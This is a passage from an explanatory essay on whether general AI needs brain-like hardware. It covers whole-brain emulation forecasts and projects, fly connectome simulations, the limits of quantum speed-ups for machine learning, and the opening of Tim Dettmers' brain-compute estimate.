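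Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to be used alongside GPUs, for jobs where their efficiency is decisive. The Australian company BrainChip already sells one for cameras and sensors that must run on very little power. Nobody has yet shown comparable power savings on a language model as large as those that write software and prove theorems.

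## Whole-brain emulation and the large brain simulations

Supporters of whole-brain emulation want to copy an entire brain, whereas most neuromorphic engineers want to borrow only a few of its methods. Supporters would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on a computer connected to a robotic or simulated body. The computer could be an ordinary digital one, but nobody can yet scan a brain in the detail required.

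### Copying without a theory

Every practical way of mapping all the synapses in a brain destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron across sections, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Researchers then assign each neuron and synapse an equation and choose values for properties such as a synapse's strength or a neuron's recovery time after firing. A computer uses the equations to update the model, typically a thousand or more times per simulated second, while signals from the body's senses enter the model and its output moves the muscles.

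Whole-brain emulation does not seem to require a theory of intelligence. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap based on a 2007 Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that building an emulation requires only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment. Someone could have both and still not know how the parts produce intelligence. In the abstract of *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, Sandberg (2013) described the idea as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

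This made emulation look like the predictable route to human-level software. The roadmap described emulation as having a well-defined goal that people might reach by extending current technology, while AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that people building an emulation would still need some understanding of the brain. They have to know which facts about a neuron to record, and that depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. To copy what a computer does, a programmer can ignore the exact currents in its transistors, because only the ones and zeros affect the result. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, so a modeller can't leave them out. Emulation is feasible only if the brain, like the computer, has a level of detail below which everything can be replaced with a simpler rule. Sandberg and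 Bostrom also assumed that brain activity is computable, or that any non-computable part makes no difference to behaviour, but Penrose denies both.

### Eleven levels of detail

The roadmap lists eleven levels at which one might model a brain. For eight of them, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the required computing power by multiplying the number of parts, the operations needed to update each part, and the updates per second. Level 5, for example, has about 10^15 compartments, short segments of neurons with their own voltages. Each compartment takes 1,000 operations to update and needs 10,000 updates a second, so the total is 10^22 FLOP/s.

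They then estimated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy that much computing power if computers kept improving at the historical rate. They based one set of dates on the trend for supercomputers and the other on the slower trend for commodity machines.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Year (supercomputer trend) | Year (commodity trend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
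| 4 | Spikes of single neurons and states of synapses | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within neurons | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Positions of protein complexes within the cell | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
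| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

On the supercomputer trend, a dollar buys ten times as much computing every 3.7 years. If a model of spiking neurons turns out to be too crude and has to include the brain's chemistry, the requirement rises from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, and the year when a fixed budget buys enough computing moves from 2019 to 2044. Modeling single molecules raises the requirement to 10^43 FLOP/s and moves the date to 2111. That is 92 years later than for spiking neurons, with the same brain, budget and computing trend. On the commodity trend, where a tenfold gain takes 6.4 years, the difference is 159 years.

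Smaller errors matter much less. The roadmap's inputs for spiking neurons multiply to 10^19, ten times the figure in its table, but correcting this would delay the date by only about four years. A budget of $1 billion instead of $1 million would bring the dates forward by 11 years on one trend and 19 on the other. The forecast depends mostly on how much biological detail an emulation needs, which nobody knew in 2008. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants chose levels 4 to 6, two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough.

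The supercomputer dates were too early for a budget of $1 million. They appear to start from Roadrunner, a machine that reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 but cost about $100 million. As a forecast for the world's fastest computer, 2019 was close, since Frontier passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022. But $1 million still buys far less computing power than that. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind that brain simulation uses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Reaching 10^18 would take about 15,000 of them and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The chip is much faster at the matrix multiplication that AI uses, but a brain simulation can't take advantage of that.

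### Robin Hanson and "emulation first"

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who took part in the 2007 workshop, made the fullest case that emulation would arrive before any other human-level AI. He explored the idea in a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). He compared emulation to moving old software to a new machine. A programmer who doesn't understand the old program can still run it unchanged by writing an emulator for the computer it ran on.

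Hanson expected emulations, or "ems", within about a century. He thought AI written by people would take longer, based on an informal survey of AI researchers. He asked how far their own subfields had come towards human abilities in the past twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way. At that rate, matching human abilities would take two to four centuries. Most of the book is about the economy that ems would create, in which employers copy the most productive ems in vast numbers and wages fall close to the cost of running one.

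The survey reasonably asked people about what they knew best, but the extrapolation assumed that progress would stay steady. Instead, it sped up soon afterwards, as companies trained much larger neural networks on much more data. Ten years after the book came out, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude. No system has met Hanson's standard for human-level AI, which was a machine that could replace people in nearly all jobs. Ems could therefore still come first in theory, but only if AI stalled for decades while emulation made rapid progress.

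Sandberg was less committed to a view on whether emulation or AI would come first. The roadmap already listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) replaced the roadmap's single dates with a probability distribution. In each of 100,000 runs, his program drew a level of detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future path for computing, and the time needed for scanning and for neuroscience. Emulation arrived once all the requirements were met.

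Among the runs of Sandberg's model in which whole-brain emulation arrived, half had it by 2064, a quarter by 2053, and only 2.4% before 2040. Computing power was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of these runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all runs, computers never became powerful enough. Sandberg warned that the model was mostly a way of combining his own guesses.

### Paul Allen and Ray Kurzweil

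Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who funded a large brain research institute in Seattle, doubted that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding how it works. In October 2011, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review, in response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that superhuman AI would transform the world by about 2045.

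Allen thought faster computers would be useless without the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways to get that software in his argument: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these to succeed by 2045. He thought neuroscience would run into a "complexity brake", because each discovery about the brain shows it to be more complicated than researchers had supposed. He and Greaves also argued against trying to copy the brain without understanding it. They said a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together, a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also reported. As for building intelligence from scratch, Allen considered existing AI too brittle, meaning that it failed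 outside its narrow speciality.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, gave the emulators' answer that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book he was criticising. More substantially, Kurzweil also argued that the genome holds far too little information to specify the brain's hundreds of trillions of connections one by one. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs, at two bits each, make about 750 million bytes. Because much of the genome is repetitive, he estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, with perhaps half of that describing the brain. Most of the brain's structure must therefore come from simple patterns repeated many times, which he thought scientists could learn.

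His calculation limits how complicated the brain's starting design can be, though a short design may still be very hard to find. It leaves out what a person learns, which is stored in the adult brain and not in the genome. Copying a particular adult therefore still requires reading all of those connections, but building a machine that can learn may not. The program that trains a language model, for example, is short, and nearly all the information in the model's weights comes from the training data.

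Allen's deadline is still almost two decades away, so his forecast remains open, but his reasons have held up poorly. He believed that human-level software would require scientific knowledge of how human thought works, and AI companies have come most of the way to such software without it, by building systems from scratch. A commenter on *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a 2011 forum discussion of the article, noticed this weakness and objected that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence. Allen's example of brittleness was that no AI could infer that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance, an inference any current chatbot can make. The commenter guessed that once an AI could do this, strong AI would not be far off.

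Kurzweil was right that software would improve faster than Allen expected, but he too had expected much of the improvement to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who denounced IBM's cat-scale simulation, had begun his own project, Blue Brain, in Lausanne in 2005. Its goal was to model a column of rat cortex in biological detail, with about 10,000 neurons of realistic shape and 100 million synapses, on an IBM supercomputer with 8,000 processors. At the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2009, Markram said that building a human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it in 10 years".

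A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 8.6 million times as many as the column. On the roadmap's supercomputer trend, computing power would grow about 500-fold in ten years. To simulate a whole brain at the same speed as the column, Markram would still have had to cut the computation per neuron by a factor of about 17,000. He would also have had to guess almost all of the wiring, since nobody had mapped more than a tiny part of a human brain.

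In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project, a broader version of the plan, as one of its two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion over ten years. Many neuroscientists thought a simulation on this scale was premature, because nobody knew enough about the brain to build it or tell whether it was working. In July 2014, after the project's leaders had dropped cognitive neuroscience from its core programme, more than 150 researchers signed an open letter to the Commission. They called the project too narrow and threatened to boycott it unless independent reviewers examined its science and management. Several hundred others added their names. A mediation committee largely sided with the critics in March 2015, and the project's board dissolved the three-person executive to which Markram belonged.

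That October, Blue Brain published its most important result, a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The simulation reproduced some activity patterns seen in real tissue. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons.

Under new leadership, the Human Brain Project concentrated on tools and data. It ended in September 2023, having cost about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS, larger versions of two neuromorphic machines (one of them Steve Furber's SpiNNaker), and personalised brain models that doctors were testing to guide epilepsy surgery. It did not produce the simulated human brain that Markram had said could be built within ten years, by 2019.

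In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as Markram had promised, using about 14,000 GPUs. According to Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, the team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number, so the simulation was not a copy of anyone's brain. It covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so it would have taken about ten hours.

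### Emulation in 2025 and 2026

Schons led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the first comprehensive review of the field since the roadmap. It reserves "emulation" for models that reproduce what happens inside a brain as well as how its owner behaves. It gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would contain the memory, or report that there was none.

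The table shows how much of various nervous systems researchers have mapped, and how much of their activity they have recorded at one time.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
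| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | A complete female brain, and a complete male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Very small areas, in patients |

Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, and that correcting the software's mistakes by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole job could take about five years and $100 million. New software corrects most tracing errors automatically, and researchers can swell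 brain tissue with a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost would still have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

Recording activity is harder, and emulators need it because a map shows which neurons connect but not exactly how they behave. The best example is the worm, which still has no faithful emulation, although scientists have had its wiring diagram for forty years and a computer chip from the 1980s could have run simple models of all its neurons. To set the models' parameters, researchers need to record the neurons' activity. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that can crawl, because the crawling worm's head swings too fast and its body bends too much for software to track the cells. In larger animals, light doesn't reach most of the brain, and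 electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain impossible for the foreseeable future.

Allen's objection to copying without understanding looks better here than his forecast about AI does. A diagram of the worm has not been enough.

The roadmap predicted that computing power and money for scanning facilities would hold emulation back most, but according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the review, the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data. The LessWrong post estimates that emulating a human brain in real time, with each neuron divided into five compartments, would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mostly to hold the data in memory. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 newer GPUs. Enough hardware for such an emulation therefore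 already exists, but nobody has the brain scan it would require.

### What the simulated flies can do

Work on fruit flies has advanced furthest. In 2024 researchers at Berkeley built a model of the whole adult fly brain from its connectome. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, roughly as in a real fly. But most of the model's neurons were inactive, and it could not learn, fly or court a mate.

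In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) points out that the model's synapses never change, so it can't form a memory. Six months later, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented the map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord that Google had helped to make. Hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly hardly used what it saw, and its creator admitted that it had been trained too heavily on a single song and could not play others.

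Even realistic movement is weak evidence that a model works like the animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fly. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, which shows that the trained network could make up for a brain that had nothing to do with the body.

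Memory may be the largest gap. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and the equations for this are well established. Learning changes the strength of synapses over minutes and hours, and adds and removes connections over days. These slower changes depend on proteins and gene activity. The LessWrong post argues that small errors in modelling them could matter a great deal, since antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all alter learning or mood by changing the brain's chemistry. If so, spiking neurons might be enough for a brain that can think for a few minutes, but one that can learn a job might need some of the detail in levels 6 and 7 of the roadmap. Researchers may find simpler rules that work well enough, but they can't yet test them properly, because the methods that show individual synapses across a whole brain work only on dead tissue.

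Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years if someone pays for it. He expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human emulation in the late 2040s, for tens of billions, though he says the human date could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many brains, so it would not have any one person's memories.

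### Possible, first or required

It is still reasonable to believe that a human brain can be emulated. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes this as "a matter of when, not if", and probably a few decades away. No result so far rules out a level of detail at which a copy of the brain would work, but nobody has demonstrated one either, even in a worm, so the claim is still open.

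Hanson predicted that emulation would come first, but it had far fewer resources than AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. With comparable funding, emulation might have come much further. Hanson misjudged which approach would attract that investment as well as which was technically easier. AI attracted it by producing useful products at every stage, while a partial brain scan has few customers.

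Few specialists claimed outright that general AI requires emulating a brain. More often, writers assumed it when they estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain and treated that as the amount needed for an intelligent machine. The assumption is false for any task that AI already does, because today's systems don't emulate a brain. People who think general AI has not yet arrived can still argue that the remaining abilities will require emulation, but they would have to explain why those abilities differ from the ones that didn't.

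Some supporters of emulation have since changed their reasons for wanting it. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting of thirty researchers near Oxford in May 2023. Many people had recently begun to expect general AI sooner, and some at the workshop hoped to speed up emulation so that software based on human minds would exist alongside AI that might not share human values. Robert McIntyre, who runs the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years. Sandberg was less hopeful in the title of his talk, where he asked whether emulation was "Too Little, Too Late?"

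The LessWrong post answers that it probably is. Its author, who wrote it with help from Claude, expects general AI within 20 years and thinks a human emulation is unlikely to come first. Superintelligent AI could then do the image analysis and much of the neuroscience, but laboratories would still have to stain and image the tissue and test the method on mice. The author estimates this would take at least six months, and more realistically over a year.

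## Quantum computers as the machine that AI would need

Neuromorphic chips and brain emulation are modeled on the brain, but the case for quantum computers usually starts from speed. A large enough quantum computer could take hours to finish some calculations that would take trillions of years with any known digital method, and some people have inferred that AI will need one. Whether AI will need one depends on which calculations a quantum computer speeds up.

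### What a quantum computer does faster

Three ordinary bits hold one of eight strings, from 000 to 111. The state of three quantum bits, or qubits, has a number called an amplitude for each of the eight, and n qubits have 2^n amplitudes. A single operation can change them all. But measuring the qubits gives only one string, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude, and the rest of the information is lost. Grabowska and Gunia cite Alexander Holevo's 1973 theorem that nobody can get more than n bits out of n qubits. A machine that simply tried every answer at once would therefore return one of them at random. Amplitudes can be negative, and useful quantum algorithms rely on this to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel while those of right answers add up.

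A digital computer can always get the same results as a quantum computer by storing all the amplitudes and updating them one by one, but it may need an enormous amount of time and memory. Fifty qubits have about 10^15 amplitudes, which would take up roughly 18 petabytes, and 300 qubits have more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Cancellation works best on problems with a hidden pattern. In 1994 Peter Shor found one in factoring. For 15, the pattern appears in the remainders when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. The remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Half of that is 2, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long to find by listing remainders, but a quantum computer can make the amplitudes of wrong lengths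 cancel. Doubling the number of digits makes Shor's algorithm take roughly eight times as long, whereas the time for the best known digital methods grows almost exponentially. Quantum computers should have a similar advantage in simulating molecules and other quantum systems, whose amplitudes multiply in the same way.

Many problems have no such pattern, and the program can only search. Suppose one of four boxes contains a prize. Finding it by opening the boxes one at a time takes 2.25 checks on average. Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm starts with an amplitude of 1/2 for each box. It checks all four in superposition, which changes the prize's amplitude to −1/2, so the average of the four amplitudes is now 1/4. It then reflects each amplitude across that average. The three that were 1/2 become 0, and the prize's becomes 1, so a measurement is certain to find the prize after one check.

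With more boxes, each round moves only a little amplitude to the prize, and a search of N boxes takes about (π/4)√N rounds. For a million boxes that is 785 rounds, against an average of 500,000 ordinary checks. This is a quadratic speed-up, much smaller than an exponential one. *Tight bounds on quantum searching* (Boyer, Brassard and colleagues, 1996) proved that no quantum method can do much better.

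The benefit also depends on how long each round takes, and error correction makes quantum operations slow. Suppose a quantum computer completes 10,000 rounds a second and a digital chip makes a trillion checks a second. The quantum computer is faster only on searches that would take the chip more than about three and a half hours. If a thousand chips share the search, the break-even time rises to 143 days. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, estimated that a quantum computer with a quadratic speed-up would need several months to overtake a digital one, even if each check needed only one arithmetic operation. In an optimisation example from *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), overtaking the digital machine would take 880,000 years with a quadratic speed-up. With a quartic speed-up, where the digital machine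 needs the fourth power of the number of quantum steps, it would take 4.9 hours.

### Loading data and reading answers

Learning from data looks like a better prospect than search because it consists mostly of operations on large grids of numbers, and quantum computers can do some of these operations exponentially faster. The best-known example is an algorithm for solving linear equations that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2008. According to *Quantum Machine Learning* (2016), the algorithm takes about (log N)² steps to solve for N unknowns, while a digital computer takes about N log N. For a million unknowns, that is about 400 steps instead of 20 million, ignoring constant factors.

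But the algorithm gives its solution as the amplitudes of a quantum state. Recovering all million values takes about a million runs, or 400 million steps, which is twenty times as many as the digital method needs. The algorithm is faster only if the user wants a summary of the solution, such as an average, whereas someone training a neural network usually wants a value for every weight.

Loading the data is just as hard. The algorithm assumes the numbers are already in superposition. Engineers have proposed quantum random access memory, or QRAM, which could supply them quickly, but *Quantum algorithms* (2023), a survey, points out that it would need about as many qubits as there are items of data. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) notes that the digital processors needed to run such a memory could often solve the original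 problem themselves.

In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published an algorithm that seemed to avoid both problems. Its output is a single product to recommend to a customer, and it came with a design for storing the data. Ewin Tang, then a student, tried to prove that no digital algorithm could match it and instead found one that came close. The design stores customers' ratings in a tree, where each branch records the combined size of the ratings below it. A quantum computer uses the tree to prepare its state, but a digital computer can also follow the tree from the top, choosing branches at random but favouring those with larger totals, to pick out the ratings that matter most. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) showed that a fairly small sample of these ratings is enough to find the main patterns of taste and make an equally good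 recommendation, so the exponential advantage had come from the way the data was stored.

Tang's algorithm was too slow for practical use, but it changed what counts as a fair comparison, and other researchers soon found digital versions of several more quantum learning algorithms. Quantum algorithms still have some advantage. In *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) proved that in the worst case a digital algorithm of Tang's type needs roughly the fourth power of the number of data lookups that a quantum one needs. If the quantum algorithm makes a thousand lookups, the digital one may need about a trillion. A gap that large might matter in practice, but the proof uses specially constructed problems and doesn't count the work of loading the data.

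Zhao and colleagues found that quantum computers can also have an exponential advantage in memory. Their machine uses each data item to rotate the state of its qubits slightly, then discards the item, so it never stores the data set. For tasks such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, they calculated that fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits could match digital methods that use between ten thousand and a million times as much memory. They also proved that, on some problems, no digital machine can do as well in one pass unless its memory is nearly as large as the data set. But reading in N items still takes about N steps, and they acknowledge that a digital machine with enough memory may be faster. AI companies already own machines with enough memory for their training data, so the quantum method could reduce the hardware they need but doesn't remove a barrier.

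### Those who expected AI to need one

The philosopher David Pearce makes one of the strongest claims, predicting that digital computers will never efficiently perform complex real-world tasks that require solving the "binding problem". This is the problem of how the brain, which processes colour, shape and movement in separate areas, lets a person see one red ball rolling past. Pearce thinks that quantum effects in the brain bind these features together, and that digital computers can't do this.

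Driverless taxis now track each pedestrian's position and direction, and language models can describe a picture of a red ball beside a blue box without swapping the colours. Early image generators often swapped them, but later ones trained on the same kind of chips rarely do. If these tasks require binding, Pearce's prediction has failed. He could reply that they don't, because the machines have no unified experience, but then it is unclear what performance would ever count as evidence against his prediction. He also predicts that digital machines will never be conscious in any interesting way, which we can't test by observing their behaviour.

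Other writers expected quantum computers to contribute without calling them necessary. Grabowska and Gunia cite a 2013 essay in which Ben Goertzel expected the technological singularity to involve many technologies, including quantum computing. They also trace the link between quantum computing and superintelligence to a 1998 paper by Nick Bostrom. Nothing that digital machines do could refute this weaker expectation, and quantum computers may still contribute, though AI has so far advanced without them.

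At the 2009 Singularity Summit, after the physicist Michael Nielsen spoke on quantum computing, Ray Kurzweil said he didn't think it was necessary for AI that could pass the Turing test, according to The New Atlantis (2009). Its correspondent observed that much of the hope for the Singularity rested on quantum computing getting around the theoretical limits of conventional computers, which it cannot do. In his own talk later that day, Kurzweil added that he didn't think quantum phenomena were involved in brain processes, the magazine reported. He was right about the Turing test, since language models on digital chips can now pass for people in typed conversation.

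### Neven and Spiropulu's "Quantum AI"

Hartmut Neven founded Google's quantum computing laboratory in 2012 and still runs it. He and Maria Spiropulu, a particle physicist at Caltech who co-founded a quantum networking company, make the most developed recent case for combining quantum computing and AI. They argue in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026) that AI with access to quantum hardware will have "capabilities inaccessible to AI running solely on classical hardware". They predict that AI will have become Quantum AI by around 2050, when by their reckoning it will be a hundred years old.

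Their clearest example is factoring. A digital supercomputer would take trillions of years to factor a 2,048-bit number, of the kind that protects much internet traffic, while a quantum computer would take hours. Because fifty years of attempts to find a fast digital method have failed, they infer that AI won't find one. This may well be true, although nobody has proved that no such method exists. But people can't factor these numbers either, so a machine doesn't need this ability to match everything people do.

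In the best scientific examples of how quantum computing could help AI, a quantum computer would calculate how electrons behave in a molecule or in fusion fuel, and AI would learn from the results. Digital simulations are often too inaccurate to provide such training data, and experiments can be too expensive. The data might greatly help an AI that designs drugs, but human chemists have never had it, which suggests that general intelligence doesn't require it.

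Spiropulu and Neven also think quantum computers could train ordinary AI in fewer steps. If the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, training a digital network takes about t × n² steps, where t is the number of passes through the data. They cite a quantum algorithm for certain networks that would take about n + t × log n. With a trillion examples and ten passes, that is about 10^12 steps instead of 10^25. However, the algorithm needs quantum random-access memory (QRAM), and they describe a large one as "still aspirational". As for whether the theoretical advantages of quantum versions of other learning methods matter in practice, they say "We don't know yet", because researchers mostly discover what works in machine learning by trial and error, and quantum computers are still too small to run the trials.

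Their most general argument is that physics determines which operations are possible, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest set available. That is plausible in the long run, but it gives no reason to expect the change by 2050, and a richer set of operations helps only with tasks that can use it. Their forecast is still unresolved, and the success of digital AI doesn't count against them because they never claim that human-level ability requires quantum hardware. They do suggest that consciousness may depend on quantum processes, but that is a separate question from performance.

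### Does anything show that intelligence is quantum?

Grabowska and Gunia, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, argued in 2024 that there is no reason to think general intelligence depends on quantum effects. They considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Several studies had found that quantum algorithms could speed up the system's decisions quadratically, but it would still have to try actions in its environment, which takes as long as before. They also considered studies in which quantum models fitted human choices better than standard ones, but argued that some non-quantum processes produce the same statistics.

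This argument shows only that there is no evidence that general AI needs quantum hardware. Digital systems have since proved major theorems and carried out long software projects, which is more direct evidence against such a need.

Grabowska and Gunia's argument from physical limits is weaker. Many writers expect superintelligence to come from ever-growing computing power. They reply that physics limits how much any machine, digital or quantum, can compute, and conclude that quantum computers cannot contribute to superintelligence. One of the limits they cite, Bremermann's limit, is about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, which is more than thirty orders of magnitude lower. The brain obeys the same physical laws, so a limit this remote can't show that machines will fail to surpass the brain.

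They also write that reaching the singularity through quantum computing seems to require solving problems that no Turing machine can solve, and efficiently solving some that take digital computers exponentially long. But they quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires only an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. People can't solve either kind of problem in this way, so a machine could surpass them without doing so either. This leaves the narrower conclusion that quantum computers can't exceed the limits of computability and give large speed-ups only on special problems.

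### What each technology has done for the other

By late 2026 no leading AI model depended on quantum hardware. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase had run the linear-equation algorithm and an optimisation algorithm on error-corrected qubits. The largest optimisation trial used 12 error-corrected qubits, built from 97 physical ones. The state of 12 qubits has 4,096 amplitudes, few enough for a phone to store and update.

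Quantum computers have made more progress on quantum problems. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* (July 2026) reports three demonstrations, involving sampling from quantum circuits and simulating quantum systems, that IBM considers beyond the reach of the best digital methods. Google's Willow chip has calculated how information spreads through a quantum system, using what Spiropulu and Neven call the first AI-relevant algorithm on which a quantum computer beat digital supercomputers. Google and researchers at Berkeley used a related calculation to work out details of the shapes of small organic molecules. With larger molecules, the method could supply training data for models that predict the structure of proteins.

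AI has done more for quantum computing than quantum computing has done for AI. A quantum computer protects its information by spreading each error-corrected qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly measuring some of them for signs of errors. A program called a decoder uses these measurements to work out which errors have occurred. AlphaQubit, a decoder from Google DeepMind and Google's quantum team, is a transformer, like most language models. It learned from simulated errors and then from real ones, and made fewer mistakes than the best human-designed decoders. Engineers also use AI to tune quantum processors and inspect the wafers they are made from.

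AI has also helped to establish what quantum computers can't do. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis stated a conjecture which implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than a digital one needs. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof, which its research system had found on the third day of a run using an unreleased Anthropic model (*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). Aaronson stressed in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that the theorem has no effect on factoring or on simulating physics and chemistry. It also doesn't rule out faster learning, because the data people want to learn from isn't random. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the main result in Chakrabarti and colleagues' paper, which shows that some quantum advantage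 in linear algebra is real.

In his 2009 talk, Nielsen suggested that a first wave of conventional AIs might learn to use quantum computing and produce a second wave of better, quantum AIs, perhaps within hours. Conventional AI now helps people build quantum computers and understand their limits, but nobody has yet built a quantum AI that rivals it.

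## Tim Dettmers and the physical limits of ordinary chips

Some people who spend their careers building AI on ordinary hardware doubt that it is enough for general AI. One of them is Tim Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and works at the Allen Institute for AI. He develops ways to run large neural networks on fewer and cheaper chips, and his methods for storing weights in four or eight bits are widely used.

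In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015), written before he started his doctorate, Dettmers quantified an argument that other sceptics had left vague. He estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and when computers would reach that rate, and treated that date as the earliest at which machines could match human intelligence. He concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century.

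### Counting a brain's operations

Ray Kurzweil had estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying the number of neurons, the number of synapses per neuron and the rate at which neurons fire. Dettmers thought this ignored most of what a neuron does. Synapses sit on dendrites, the branching fibres that carry signals towards the cell body. Experiments published in 2013 showed that dendrites produce spikes of their own, which help neurons in the visual system respond to the orientation of an object. Dettmers compared this to a convolutional network, a type then used to recognise images. Such a network slides small grids of weights across its input and often keeps only the strongest responses. He concluded that a single neuron does about as much processing as a small convolutional network.

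His estimate multiplies four groups of numbers.

| Factor | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 8.6 × 10^10 | Neurons in an adult brain |
| 200 | Rounds of computation per second |
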